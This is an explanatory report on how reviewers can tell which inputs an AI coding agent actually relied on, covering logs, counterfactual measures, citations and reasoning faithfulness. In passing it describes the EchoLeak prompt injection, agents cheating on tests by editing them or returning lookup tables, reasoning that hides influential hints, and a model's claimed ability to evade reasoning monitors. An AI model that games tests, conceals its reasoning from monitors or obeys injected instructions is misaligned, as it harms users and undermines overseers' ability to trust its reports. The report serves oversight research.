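# How to find out which inputs an AI agent actually relied on

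## What it means for an agent to rely on an input

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. A coding assistant, a common kind of agent, receives a task in ordinary language, searches a code repository, edits its files and runs its tests. It reads far more text than it acts on. Reviewers and investigators often want to know which pieces of that text, its inputs, changed what it did, but the ordinary records of a run don't show this. Several methods are meant to identify these inputs, but all of them require a definition of reliance first, because people use the word for several different things.

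### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The software around the model assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will read. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that prints a file. If it makes a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output (the tool result) to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model responds with a message and no tool call. An action is any step the model takes in this loop, such as a search, a file edit or the final message.

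Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only this growing prompt to work from. The prompt cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that it can handle in one call, including its output. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so Codex compacts long conversations by replacing the accumulated items with a shorter list. A file that the assistant read in full at the start may then remain only in condensed form. Part of the condensed version is encrypted, so an outsider cannot check what it kept.

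Codex fills much of the prompt before the user's request with its permission rules, any developer settings, instructions from several sources and a description of the working directory. One of those sources is AGENTS.md, a plain text file kept in a project's repository. The format's official site, *AGENTS.md*, describes it as a README for agents, with set-up commands, code style and testing instructions, and reports that more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the file's contents are added to the prompt with the other start-up material. The model therefore reads AGENTS.md without making a tool call to open it.

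A run usually leaves two records. The software around the model keeps a tool-call log, which lists the tools the model called, with their arguments and results. The transcript is fuller and contains the instructions, visible reasoning, tool calls and tool results in order. Even a transcript can be incomplete. For example, Codex receives the model's reasoning as an encrypted item with a readable summary attached.

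### An invented example

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug in a calendar program. The developer pastes in an issue from a user in Berlin who complains that imported appointments show up two hours late in summer. The repository has an AGENTS.md file with instructions to use zoneinfo, the time-zone module in Python's standard library, and to add no outside packages. The assistant opens config.py, which sets the program's default zone to Europe/Berlin, and parser.py, which treats every timestamp as UTC. It runs a test, which fails with output that also contains Europe/Berlin. The assistant then edits parser.py to use zoneinfo to assign "Europe/Berlin" to any timestamp without a zone, and the test passes.

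Another possible influence is outside the prompt. The developer is working on an old copy of the program. Its maintainers have since published their own fix, and the model may have learned it in training.

What did the assistant rely on? The log, the assistant's own summary and an auditor model (a separate model that infers from the transcript which inputs the agent relied on) could produce three different lists:

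| Input | Tool-call log | Assistant's summary | Auditor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | no | yes | no |
| AGENTS.md | no | no | yes |
| config.py | yes | no | no |
| parser.py | yes | yes | yes |
| Failing test | yes | yes | yes |
| Published fix, from training | no | no | no |

The log includes only what tool calls fetched, so it misses the issue, which came with the request, and AGENTS.md, which was loaded at start-up. The summary gives the developer a simple account of a complaint and a test that confirmed it. The auditor model includes AGENTS.md because the edit uses the module that the file prescribes, and leaves out the issue because the test seems to provide the same information. Each list is reasonable, and the table doesn't show which is right. The lists all include the failing test, but this is weak evidence that the agent relied on it, since a model that remembered the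 published fix might have written the same edit without running any test.

### Available, opened, exposed, used, decisive

Part of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing five states that an input can be in. An input is *available* if the agent could have reached it, as with every file in the repository. It is *opened* once a tool call reads it. It is *exposed* if its text was ever in the model's context. It is *used* if it affected an action, which is what reliance means. It is *decisive* if the action would not have happened without it.

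An input can skip one of these stages. AGENTS.md in the example was exposed but never opened. A tool call can also open a long file and return only the first part, which leaves the rest unexposed. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) notes that Codex by default cuts off the combined instructions at 32 KiB, so the last lines of a very long instruction file are available to the assistant but never reach the model. Compaction can also remove text that was in the prompt earlier, so it may be gone by the time the assistant makes the edit in question.

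*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a curated review of 71 works on tracing what agents do, gives "use" a weaker meaning than reliance. A step uses an input if the surrounding software supplied the input to that step, which amounts to exposure. The review reserves "depend-on" for inputs that made a difference to behaviour, so a step may consume ten items and depend on one. It also separates whether a step happened at all from what form it took. For example, the failing test may have set off the edit to parser.py while AGENTS.md shaped the code inside it. Both count as reliance in this report, but a method built to detect only one kind would miss the other.

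### Reliance as a difference in probability

A language model does not attach a single fixed action to a given prompt. It gives each possible continuation a probability, and the software draws one. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, write the history before an action as everything the agent has seen and done so far: the initial request, then its actions and the observations that came back. Call that history H, the action a and the input x. The reliance of a on x is then

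P(a | H) − P(a | H without x)

that is, the probability of the action given the full history, minus its probability given the same history with the input taken out.

In a made-up example, the assistant would write an edit that uses zoneinfo in 80 of 100 runs with the full history, and in 30 of 100 without AGENTS.md. Its reliance on the file is therefore 0.5. The assistant used the file, but the file was not strictly decisive, since the assistant would sometimes have chosen zoneinfo without it. If the count without config.py is 79 of 100, reliance on config.py is 0.01, which would take a very large number of runs to distinguish from zero. Reliance can also be negative, when an input made the action less likely and the agent took it anyway. If the model had memorized the published fix, every input in the prompt might correctly score near zero, since none of them would have had much effect on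 the edit.

The definition leaves open what counts as "the action". It could be one exact edit, character for character. The probability of that edit is tiny with or without any given input, so the difference between the two probabilities is of little help. Qian and colleagues subtract the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which measures their ratio. A fall from 0.02 to 0.001 is a difference of only 0.019, but it is a twentyfold drop. The action could also be a class of edits, such as "any edit that uses zoneinfo". The result then depends heavily on which class is chosen. For example, AGENTS.md may account for most of the assistant's choice of module and none of its choice of Berlin.

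Other work measures an input's effect on the result of the whole run. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) defines this effect as U(τ) − U(τ[e → ∅]), where τ is the run, e is the deleted event and U is a score for how well the run turned out. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) scores each run between 0 and 1 and measures how that score changes after an intervention on one step. These measures suit debugging a failure, but they can miss the kind of reliance at issue here. If the test passes with or without AGENTS.md, deleting the file has no effect on the outcome, even though the file changed the code the agent wrote.

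A harder ambiguity in "the history without the input" is whether that history keeps the later steps the input led to. The issue text may have led the assistant to open config.py. Deleting only the issue text, just before the edit, leaves the contents of config.py in the prompt and measures the issue's direct effect. Rerunning the assistant from the original request without the issue text measures the total effect, which includes the issue's influence through later steps. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that a step can have almost no direct effect and a large total one, purely because it changed what a later step did. The direct and indirect effects can even cancel out. In a four-step artificial chain with a known structure, Mahale found that the total effect of the most important step was exactly zero in about one run in ten, although its direct effect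 in those runs was clearly not zero. The paper is a single-author preprint whose planned experiment on a live system has not been run, so how often this happens with real agents is unknown. Even so, a measured effect of zero does not prove that an input did nothing. Redundant inputs, such as the three that all mention Berlin, are another reason for caution.

In every version, reliance is a claim about what would have happened. P(a | H without x) refers to runs in which the input was missing, but the input was present in the actual run. A longer log would not help, because it would still record only what happened. An ordinary record doesn't give P(a | H) either, since a single run shows that the assistant made the edit, but not whether it would do so nearly always or one time in five.

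A small test by Griffiths shows how a single comparison can mislead. Griffiths ran GitHub's Copilot command-line assistant on two identical copies of one repository, one with a twelve-line AGENTS.md and one without. On the harder of two tasks, the first pair of runs suggested that the file made the assistant 44% slower and 41% more expensive. After five runs per condition, the medians instead showed an advantage of 9 to 10% with the file. This is weak evidence that AGENTS.md helps, because the test covered only one repository with five runs per condition and was published by the foundation that looks after the format. It is still decent evidence that one run with an input and one without cannot establish what the input did.

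### How a link gets into the record

If no log records reliance, any statement that "the edit depended on AGENTS.md" must come from somewhere else, and it helps to know where. Wang and colleagues propose labelling every recorded link between an input and a step or claim with one of four origins.

An *instrumented* link, such as "This step received the contents of config.py", comes from the software that runs the agent, and anyone can reproduce it from the log. An *inferred* link is assigned afterward by a person or a model. A *declared* link is the agent's own assertion, such as a citation or the sentence "I changed the parser because of the failing test". A *derived* link is computed from other links. If the test output went into a note and the note went into the closing message, a program can work out that the test output may have contributed to the message, but not that it did.

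In this scheme, reliance is always inferred except when the software itself starts a step in response to an event, such as an automatic retry after an error. The log can then record the cause directly. Declared links rank as the weakest, and these include the model's visible reasoning, because it is text the model produced and may not match the computation behind the action. How unreliable such self-reports are has to be tested by experiment. Some builders of detailed logs also distinguish recorded links from evidence of reliance. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that links each model call to the tool calls, decisions and audit records that followed from it. The paper presents these causal links as structural relations among records and does not claim that the content of an input caused a particular decision.

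The scheme's "inferred" label is too broad. It covers both a result from a hundred re-runs with the input removed and an auditor model's opinion after one reading of the transcript, which deserve very different degrees of trust. Readers most need to know how someone made the inference and whether anyone checked it, and a record marked only "inferred" omits both.

### Who needs the answer

Code reviewers have the most everyday use for knowing which input an agent relied on. In the example, the assistant wrote "Europe/Berlin" into parser.py, and the code is identical whether it took the zone from config.py or from the issue. If it used config.py, it followed the project's own default, and the reviewer might merely ask it to read the setting instead of copying it. If it used the issue, it built one user's location into everybody's calendar, and the reviewer should reject the edit. The maintainers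 of AGENTS.md also benefit from knowing which instructions affect the agent's work, because an instruction that changes nothing still takes up room in every prompt.

Incident investigators start from harm that has already happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. The public advisories described what happened but left out the information needed to explain how and why the assistant complied. The paper argues that investigators need detailed activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools, and sometimes access to the same model version and runtime environment so that they can re-simulate the incident. In the paper's coding example, an assistant that is adding payments to a web application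 overlooks an existing endpoint and plans a duplicate. An investigator can use the five states to decide what to repair here. The search tool is at fault if the endpoint's code never reached the model, but better search will not help if the code was in the prompt and made no difference.

By Mahale's reading of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, have had to investigate serious incidents since 2 August 2026 but do not have to keep logs until 2 December 2027. Mahale estimates that most monitoring tools already let an investigator put the steps of a run in order. Re-running one step with a change while holding the rest fixed requires a more detailed record, which the Act does not mandate.

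Safety evaluators care about reliance even when nothing has gone wrong. Qian and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that is asked about a late parcel and immediately issues a refund. The customer is happy and no error appears. But the agent acted on a stored memory that refunds had earned good feedback, and it would presumably do the same for the next customer who asks a simple question. An evaluator who knows about this reliance can test the agent without the memory and count the refund as a fault. Knowing which inputs reached the model also keeps evaluators from being falsely reassured. If an evaluator plants a malicious instruction in a file and the agent does nothing harmful, the result counts as resistance only if the model actually received the instruction.

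## What tool-call logs show and where they stop

A tool-call log is the natural place to check whether an instruction in a file ever reached the model. Coding assistants already save much of the information needed. Asymmetric Research's *Understanding Agents* explains that Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both store session files on the developer's machine, with the user's prompts, summaries of the model's reasoning and the commands the agent ran.

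In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) analysed every transcript that Copilot's agent mode had left on one Intel developer's workstation. The transcripts covered 45 sessions of real work between April and October 2026 and contained 20,577 tool executions. Some questions can be answered directly from them, such as whether an edit the agent requested was completed. Of 3,548 requested edits, 40 failed or never completed. A log that records requests without waiting for results would list those 40 as done.

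Other questions need interpretation, even when everything relevant is in the record. Khan and K S measured how often the agent handed work back without checking its last code edit. Their first set of rules gave a figure of 42.1% of 893 code-editing episodes, where an episode is everything between one human prompt and the next. The first author then read samples of 30 episodes and found checks that the rules had missed, such as a one-line command that imports the edited module to see whether it loads. The fourth set of rules, applied to the same transcripts, gave 25.1%, and a correction for the remaining errors brought this to 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. Even the final rules count a failed test as a check, because they detect only that a test ran. The rates come from one developer and one product, but anyone using a tool-call log this way has to decide what each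 command was for.

### A record the agent cannot write

A log is weak evidence about an agent if the agent can write to it. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant for scientists in which the application logs the agent's tool calls and the agent has no tool for writing to the log. The agent keeps its own account of its reasoning in a separate notebook. Each line of the log covers one call and lists the tool, its arguments, the time, the model and the files that the call read or wrote. Each file also gets a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if a single character changes.

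Every link between a step and a file is labelled *observed*, *inferred* or *declared*. A link is observed when the tool call names the file, as a read or edit command does. A shell command can run a script that touches many files not named in the command, so the application compares the working folder before and after the command. It labels these changes observed too, unless a neighbouring step could have made them, in which case it labels them inferred. A link is declared when the only evidence for it is the model's own statement, and the application never upgrades it. These labels only loosely match those of Wang and colleagues. They call an observed link "instrumented", but "inferred" here means it is uncertain which step changed a file and has nothing to do with influence on the model.

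The folder comparison shows which files a command changed but not which files it only read, and this gap matters for coding assistants. Even if the assistant in the calendar example had never opened config.py, the test program could have loaded the file and passed the time zone to the model through the test output. The log would then have an entry for the test but perhaps none for config.py.

Withholding a file-editing tool does not make the log safe either, since an agent that can run shell commands may be able to use them to edit files. Khan and K S protect their prototype's log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. When they altered one entry in the middle of a log of 42,398 events, the verification program detected the change. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate all the later codes,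 so a copy of the newest code has to be kept where the agent cannot reach it.

Trustworthy logs also raise a privacy problem. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access tokens in 16 of the 45 sessions, across 1,326 records. Their prototype therefore stores no prompts, commands or file contents, and replaces file paths with codes. Such a log is safer to share, but it can only show that the agent opened config.py. An investigator needs the text to find out which lines of the file reached the model.

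### Viewed code and used code

Agents open a lot of code that may not affect their edits. *ContextBench* (2026) tries to measure how much of the relevant code viewed by agents is then used. In each of its 1,136 tasks, drawn from 66 repositories, the agent must resolve a reported issue. For every task, developers marked the code needed for the fix, called the gold context. They tested their choice by giving GPT-5 only that code and checking whether at least one of five attempts passed the project's tests.

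The benchmark records which code an agent views during a run. Just before submitting its fix, the agent must also list the code it used. The usage drop compares the two:

usage drop = 1 − |D ∩ G| / |V ∩ G|

G is the gold context, V is everything the agent viewed and D is the list it gave at the end. If an agent viewed 100 lines of gold context and listed 80 of them, the drop is 0.2. On a subset of 500 tasks, the average drop for four models from 2025 was 0.179 (GPT-5), 0.196 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), 0.431 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.435 (Mistral's Devstral 2).

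*ContextBench* treats the missing code as unused, but the measure cannot establish this because D is the agent's own report. The prompt's main request is for the code the agent "used" to generate the patch, but its detailed requirements call for the sections the agent "examined", which is a different request. An agent may also read a function, conclude that the bug is elsewhere and leave the function off its list, even though reading it changed where the agent looked next. The formula also doesn't require the agent to have viewed what it lists, so naming gold context it never opened makes the drop smaller.

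Even a record of which files an agent viewed can depend on the agent's own account. In one Devstral 2 run that the paper reproduces, the model wrote a block stating that it was looking at lines 1 to 100 of a source file in Django, a web framework, but the command that followed only searched for file names. The response contained 107 commands, and the surrounding software rejected it because the software accepts only one command at a time. In K-Dense BYOK's terms, the view of that file was declared but never observed.

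The figures support the conclusion that agents view relevant code they later don't name, and that the amount varies a lot between models. Counting every opened file in a log as an influence probably overcounts by more than the usage drop suggests, since that measure ignores all the code outside the gold context. But neither the log nor the list shows how much of the viewed code made a difference. Comparing an agent's citations with what it viewed can expose a false citation, but the agent may not have relied on a source that passes this check.

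### Following a distinctive value

A log is more informative when part of an input is distinctive enough to recognise in the agent's answer. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) used this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* with PHREEQC, a geochemistry simulator that always produces the same output from the same input. Agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by writing and running simulations. For 137 of the questions, the answer was a number, and the wrong options typically differed from the right one only in the last digit. Zhang and colleagues repeated all 11,007 simulations in 5,773 logged runs and searched every tool result the agents had received.

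This let them split accuracy on the numeric questions into stages:

accuracy = p × s × c + u

Here p is the share of runs in which one of the agent's simulations printed the right value. Of those runs, s is the share in which the value reached the agent. Of the runs in which it did, c is the share in which the agent chose the right option. Finally, u is the share of all runs in which the agent answered correctly without seeing the right value, for example by picking the nearest option.

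The experiment varied how the simulator's report reached the agent. In one condition the software pasted the report into the tool result. In another it saved the report to a file and gave the agent a table of contents. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| Delivery of the report | Saw no part of the report | Computed the value (p) | Saw it (s) | Answered with it (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted into the tool result | 0% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
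| Saved to a file | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| Saved to a file, with an instruction to answer from it | 0% | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% |

The agent computed the right value about as often in each condition. But when the report was in a file, the agent often ignored it and read a second output file instead. That file, which the agent had set the simulator to create, gives the same results with more digits. On one question about acidity, GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in the second file and chose the option 2.750. The unopened report gave the correct value, 2.751.

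The extra digits show which file the answer came from, even though both files contain the same result. But c measures correct answers, not reliance. The acidity run counts as a failure at the third stage, although the agent almost certainly took its answer from the number it had seen. The logs also weren't enough to show that the choice of file was causing the errors, so Zhang and colleagues had to change the instructions. Telling the agent to answer from the report fixed the problem, while telling it to round correctly did not.

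Matching by number can mislead, because the right number may also appear on a line about another quantity. Zhang and colleagues read 58 numeric runs by hand and agreed with the automatic labels in 52. Their main results also held on the 93 questions whose right value occurs only once in the reference report. Code in a repository seldom has such unambiguous markers. In the calendar example, a search for "Europe/Berlin" would match both config.py and the test output.

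### Memory leaves no entry

Logs also undercount the inputs an agent relied on, because a model can use what it learned about a repository in training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks based on real GitHub issues. The models had no access to the repository, the official fix or the tests. Human experts divided each issue description into pieces, ordered from broad to specific, and first gave the model only the task's identifier and a few pieces. After each round, they compared its response with the hidden reference material, looking for task details that had not yet appeared in the prompt. They then either revealed more of the issue or stopped and asked the model for more concrete details.

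Every model showed clear signs of recall on over 65% of the tasks. The experts graded these signs by specificity. At the lowest grade, a model named the affected files or functions, and at the next it described the logic of the repair. At the highest, it produced details of the patch or its tests, which happened on more than 18% of the tasks. The lower grades are weaker evidence that a model had seen the particular issue, since one that knows Django well might guess the right file from a partial description. Guessing is a much less plausible explanation when a model reproduces the changed lines, unless the fix has only one obvious form.

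An agent may be able to recall a fix without relying on it during a run. A second experiment by Chen and colleagues tests reliance more directly. They reworded the issues and disguised the repositories by changing names, reordering definitions and rewriting some of the code, without changing what the programs did. Across four models, the share of tasks solved in a single run fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The disguise might have made the tasks harder, so they also tried it with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after that model's release. The model solved 17.27% of them, or about 19 tasks, both with and without the disguise. This suggests that much of the fall on SWE-bench Verified came from lost familiarity, although the control is weak because it covers only one model with about 19 successes.

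An agent's familiarity with a repository can also make its log misleadingly short. On one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository, where familiar names led it almost directly to the right file, and 217 in the disguised copy. It produced the same patch both times. A reviewer who saw only the shorter log might conclude that the fix came entirely from the few files listed there.

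### What a log can prove

A complete log can prove that the model received a particular text, such as the contents of config.py, because it records each tool result exactly as the software sent it to the model, after any truncation. It must also include the instructions loaded at start-up and whatever replaced the earlier conversation when the software compacted it. A list of commands and file names is far from complete.

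The same record can usually prove that an agent did not see an input during a run, which is often more useful. Asymmetric Research, a security firm, had agents audit the code of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login, and used their session files to map which lines they read. Over five runs each, GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting read a median of about 17,700 lines, and Claude Opus 4.6 at "high" read a median of about 31,800. The firm warns against treating coverage as a measure of quality, but notes that an agent cannot find bugs in code it never looked at. That rule is sound for private code, but OpenSSH is public, so a model may remember parts of it from training and could conceivably report a bug in a file it did not open during the audit.

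An agent cannot have relied on a text that the model never received, either during the run or in training. An auditor model that names such a text is wrong, so logs are a useful but partial test of auditors. However, proof that the model received a text does not prove that the agent relied on it. A perfect log of the calendar run would show that the model received both the issue and config.py before the edit, but not which one the agent took the time zone from.

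## What agents say they used

A reviewer who wants to know whether "Europe/Berlin" came from config.py or from the issue could ask the assistant. The answer would be a self-report, which agents produce in three main forms. Many models write visible reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they act. A final report may cite files and lines as evidence. And some software won't run a tool call until the model gives a reason for it. The model generates all of this text, so any of it can leave out an input that changed the action or name one that didn't.

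### Citations in a final report

*VULCONTEXTBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents cite the code that a security finding depends on. In each of the 111 tasks, the agent gets a repository and a commit (a recorded change to the code) that introduced a real vulnerability, but no description of the vulnerability and no fix. The agent must explore the repository, decide whether the commit is dangerous and submit a report with a verdict, an explanation and a list of evidence. Each item of evidence gives a file, a range of lines, their role in the vulnerability and a short justification.

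To decide what a good list would contain, Li and colleagues gave two other agents the fix and the public description and had them propose the relevant code. An annotator then reviewed every proposal, which resulted in 464 blocks of code, typically whole functions. GPT-5.5 identified the vulnerability in 75.1% of attempts when it had the commit and these blocks, and in 27.0% with only the commit.

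For each agent, the benchmark records what share of the lines in these blocks it opened and what share it cited:

| Model | Opened | Cited | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.1% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.8% | 33.6% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.7% | 32.3% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4% | 13.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.3% | 12.9% | 46.9% |
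| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.1% | 8.9% | 17.1% |

Qwen3-Coder-Next left most of the relevant code it opened off its list, but as in *ContextBench*, unlisted code may still have influenced the agent, and here the prompt asked only for code the agents considered necessary as evidence. On average, the agents cited 62.0% of the code that introduced the vulnerability, but only 23.7% of the definitions and settings elsewhere that this code depended on. An agent's report doesn't show whether it omitted a definition because it never understood why the definition mattered, or because it understood and took the point for granted.

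The scoring also penalises precise citations. An agent that cites the three important lines of a forty-line function gets credit for only three lines. When Li and colleagues counted only the lines that the official fix changed, GPT-5.5's cited share rose to 50.3%, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's rose only to 17.7%. Precise citation may therefore explain a fair part of GPT-5.5's gap but little of Qwen3-Coder-Next's.

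Gemini 3.1 Pro cited almost as little code as Qwen3-Coder-Next but reached the correct verdict far more often. It may have used code that it didn't cite, needed less code, or remembered the vulnerability from training. The verdicts don't show which of these explanations is right. They are also a crude measure, because every commit in the set introduces a vulnerability, so an agent that always answered yes would score 100%.

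A citation doesn't prove use either, since an agent can reach its verdict first and then add a function that fits.

### The planted-hint test

A model's visible reasoning can omit an input that changed its answer, though it looks more promising than a citation because the model writes it before it acts. Researchers test for such omissions by planting an input whose effect they can measure. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this design to Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. It also reports that when Yanda Chen and colleagues used the design in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25%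 of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young ran the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer and that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Another hint was a fake answer key, attached to the question, that listed the wrong answer as correct. Hints given as text changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

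Reasoning can mention a hint without depending on it. For example, a model might note that the professor prefers C and then give a separate argument for C. Young's judge models therefore had to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning needed it to reach the answer. Young applied this test in two ways. One procedure first searched for keywords that suggested an acknowledgement, counted every match as one, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three judges. It gave an acknowledgement rate of 82.6%. The other had Claude Sonnet 4 judge every case and gave a rate of 69.7%.

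The difference was much larger for the professor hint, at 97.3% under the first procedure and 53.9% under the second. Models seem to have often mentioned the professor without, in Sonnet's judgement, basing their argument on the professor's opinion. But the fake answer key scored lower under the first procedure (60.4%) than under the second (69.9%), so the distinction between mentioning a hint and depending on it doesn't fully explain the gap. Young also had no human labels to show which procedure was more accurate. The "load-bearing" label describes the hint's role in the written argument, and only the comparison between the two runs shows that the hint changed the answer.

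These rates probably don't carry over to other settings. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader standard for acknowledgement. Rates also varied by type of hint. According to Sonnet's classifications, models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those about an earlier conversation. Young also cites an experiment on logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If coding assistants behave similarly, their reasoning will be least informative about ordinary useful inputs such as config.py. None of these experiments used a repository, but researchers have since tested what coding assistants disclose about their memory files.

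A reviewer who sees only the final answer has even less evidence. A keyword search found the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question omits most of the reasoning anyway.

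### Does silence make reasoning unfaithful?

Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the planted-hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation is spread over many operations, so any short account in words must omit some of it. Their evidence comes mainly from three small models, with some experiments repeated on two larger ones.

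Researchers first used three dots to replace reasoning that had failed the hint test. If the answer changed, the model had been using the reasoning. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. They also edited a model's parameters to make it unlearn individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning a single step changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

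A further experiment separated two routes by which a hint could affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer. The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with the hint:

direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

The indirect effect measures how the new reasoning affects the answer after the hint is removed. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so part of the hint's influence reached the answer through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

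Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would name the hint. With the professor hint, that chance reached nearly 90% for one small model at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two. With the other kinds of hint, it barely rose for the small models. This is their weakest evidence, because a model that names the hint in only 13% of responses already has an 89% chance of naming it at least once in 16. They reply that chance mentions should become more common at a similar rate for every hint, but a very low rate per response would also produce a nearly flat curve. Investigators also usually have only one transcript.

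The model they used to detect mentions of the hint was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. But the three-dots and unlearning results still held when Zaman and Srivastava kept only cases in which none of the hint's words appeared.

The two sets of findings are compatible. The hint tests show that reasoning often omits an input that changed the answer, and Zaman and Srivastava show that such reasoning can still help produce the answer. For someone trying to identify inputs, the omission is the bigger problem. Suppose the calendar assistant wrote, "These timestamps are Berlin local time, so I'll attach that zone." That reasoning might have contributed to the edit, but it doesn't show whether the assistant got Berlin from config.py or from the issue.

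*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) helps sort out the dispute by dividing faithfulness into three properties. Reasoning is *sufficient* if it determines the answer. It is *complete* if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known. It is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer. The three-dots experiment tests necessity, and the planted-hint test is aimed at completeness. But the Berlin sentence could have all three properties with respect to the choice of zone and still not name its source.

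In another experiment, closer to coding work, Jia and colleagues trained a small model to repair faulty programs and rewarded it for passing a set of visible tests. The model learned to return lookup tables of the answers those tests expected, so it passed almost all of them but only about 32% of hidden tests. After ordinary training, its reasoning almost never contained the lookup table, although the code plainly relied on the visible tests. When they used a different training method, in which only the reasoning text contributed directly to parameter updates, the model cheated about as much, but its reasoning showed the lookup table far more often. How a developer trains a model therefore partly determines whether its reasoning shows what it relied on.

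### What developers say about their own models

The model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is roughly how well someone can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. OpenAI also states that models like Astra could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though this is largely based on tests in which the model was told to do so. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts are more worried that other companies will adopt and extend Astra's "looped" design until models reason in ways that people can't read at all.

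Anthropic (2025) states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it still avoided training on the model's chain of thought. The usual worry is that such training may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to whoever grades it. Avoiding it removes one source of distortion but doesn't make the reasoning complete. Jia and colleagues rewarded their small model only for passing tests, and its reasoning still left out the lookup table.

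Young notes that most open-weight reasoning models expose their reasoning, but someone who investigates a Codex run can read only a summary, because the reasoning itself is encrypted. The summary may omit an input that the reasoning mentioned.

### Reasons demanded before each tool call

Another approach is to make the model explain each step before it sees the result. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, built an agent whose shell tool requires a type and a reason with every command. The model picks the type from a list of seven. Three are for commands that only read or test things, and the other four are for set-up, lasting changes, reversals and clean-up. The reason is free text of at least 20 characters. If either field is missing or invalid, the software rejects the command and the model has to submit it again.

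Like K-Dense BYOK, the software keeps a log that the agent cannot edit and compares the workspace before and after each command. It also checks the changes against the declared type. If the model declares that it is testing a hypothesis but runs a command that comments out an assertion in test.py, the declaration is false because the test file has changed. A declaration of clean-up is false if the command deletes a file that the agent didn't create.

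Bobadilla and colleagues tried the system on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass the tests only by cheating, either by changing them or by tailoring its code to them. Two open-weight models completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. In 44 of these, two human raters found that the model's stated reason disclosed the cheat. One stated reason, for example, was to replace a formula with a table of expected values so that the tests would pass.

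Comparing declared types with file changes revealed contradictions in only three of the 49 runs, and the stated reasons had already disclosed all three. There were so few partly because the models usually edited code with separate file tools. The software itself assigns a type to those calls, so there is no declared type to contradict.

The models were therefore surprisingly open about cheating, but the 44 out of 49 doesn't measure how often a reviewer would catch it. The raters looked at calls that the researchers had already identified as part of a cheat, while a reviewer would have to find those calls among many innocent ones. The experiment also had no comparison group without mandatory reasons, so it doesn't show how much the requirement added.

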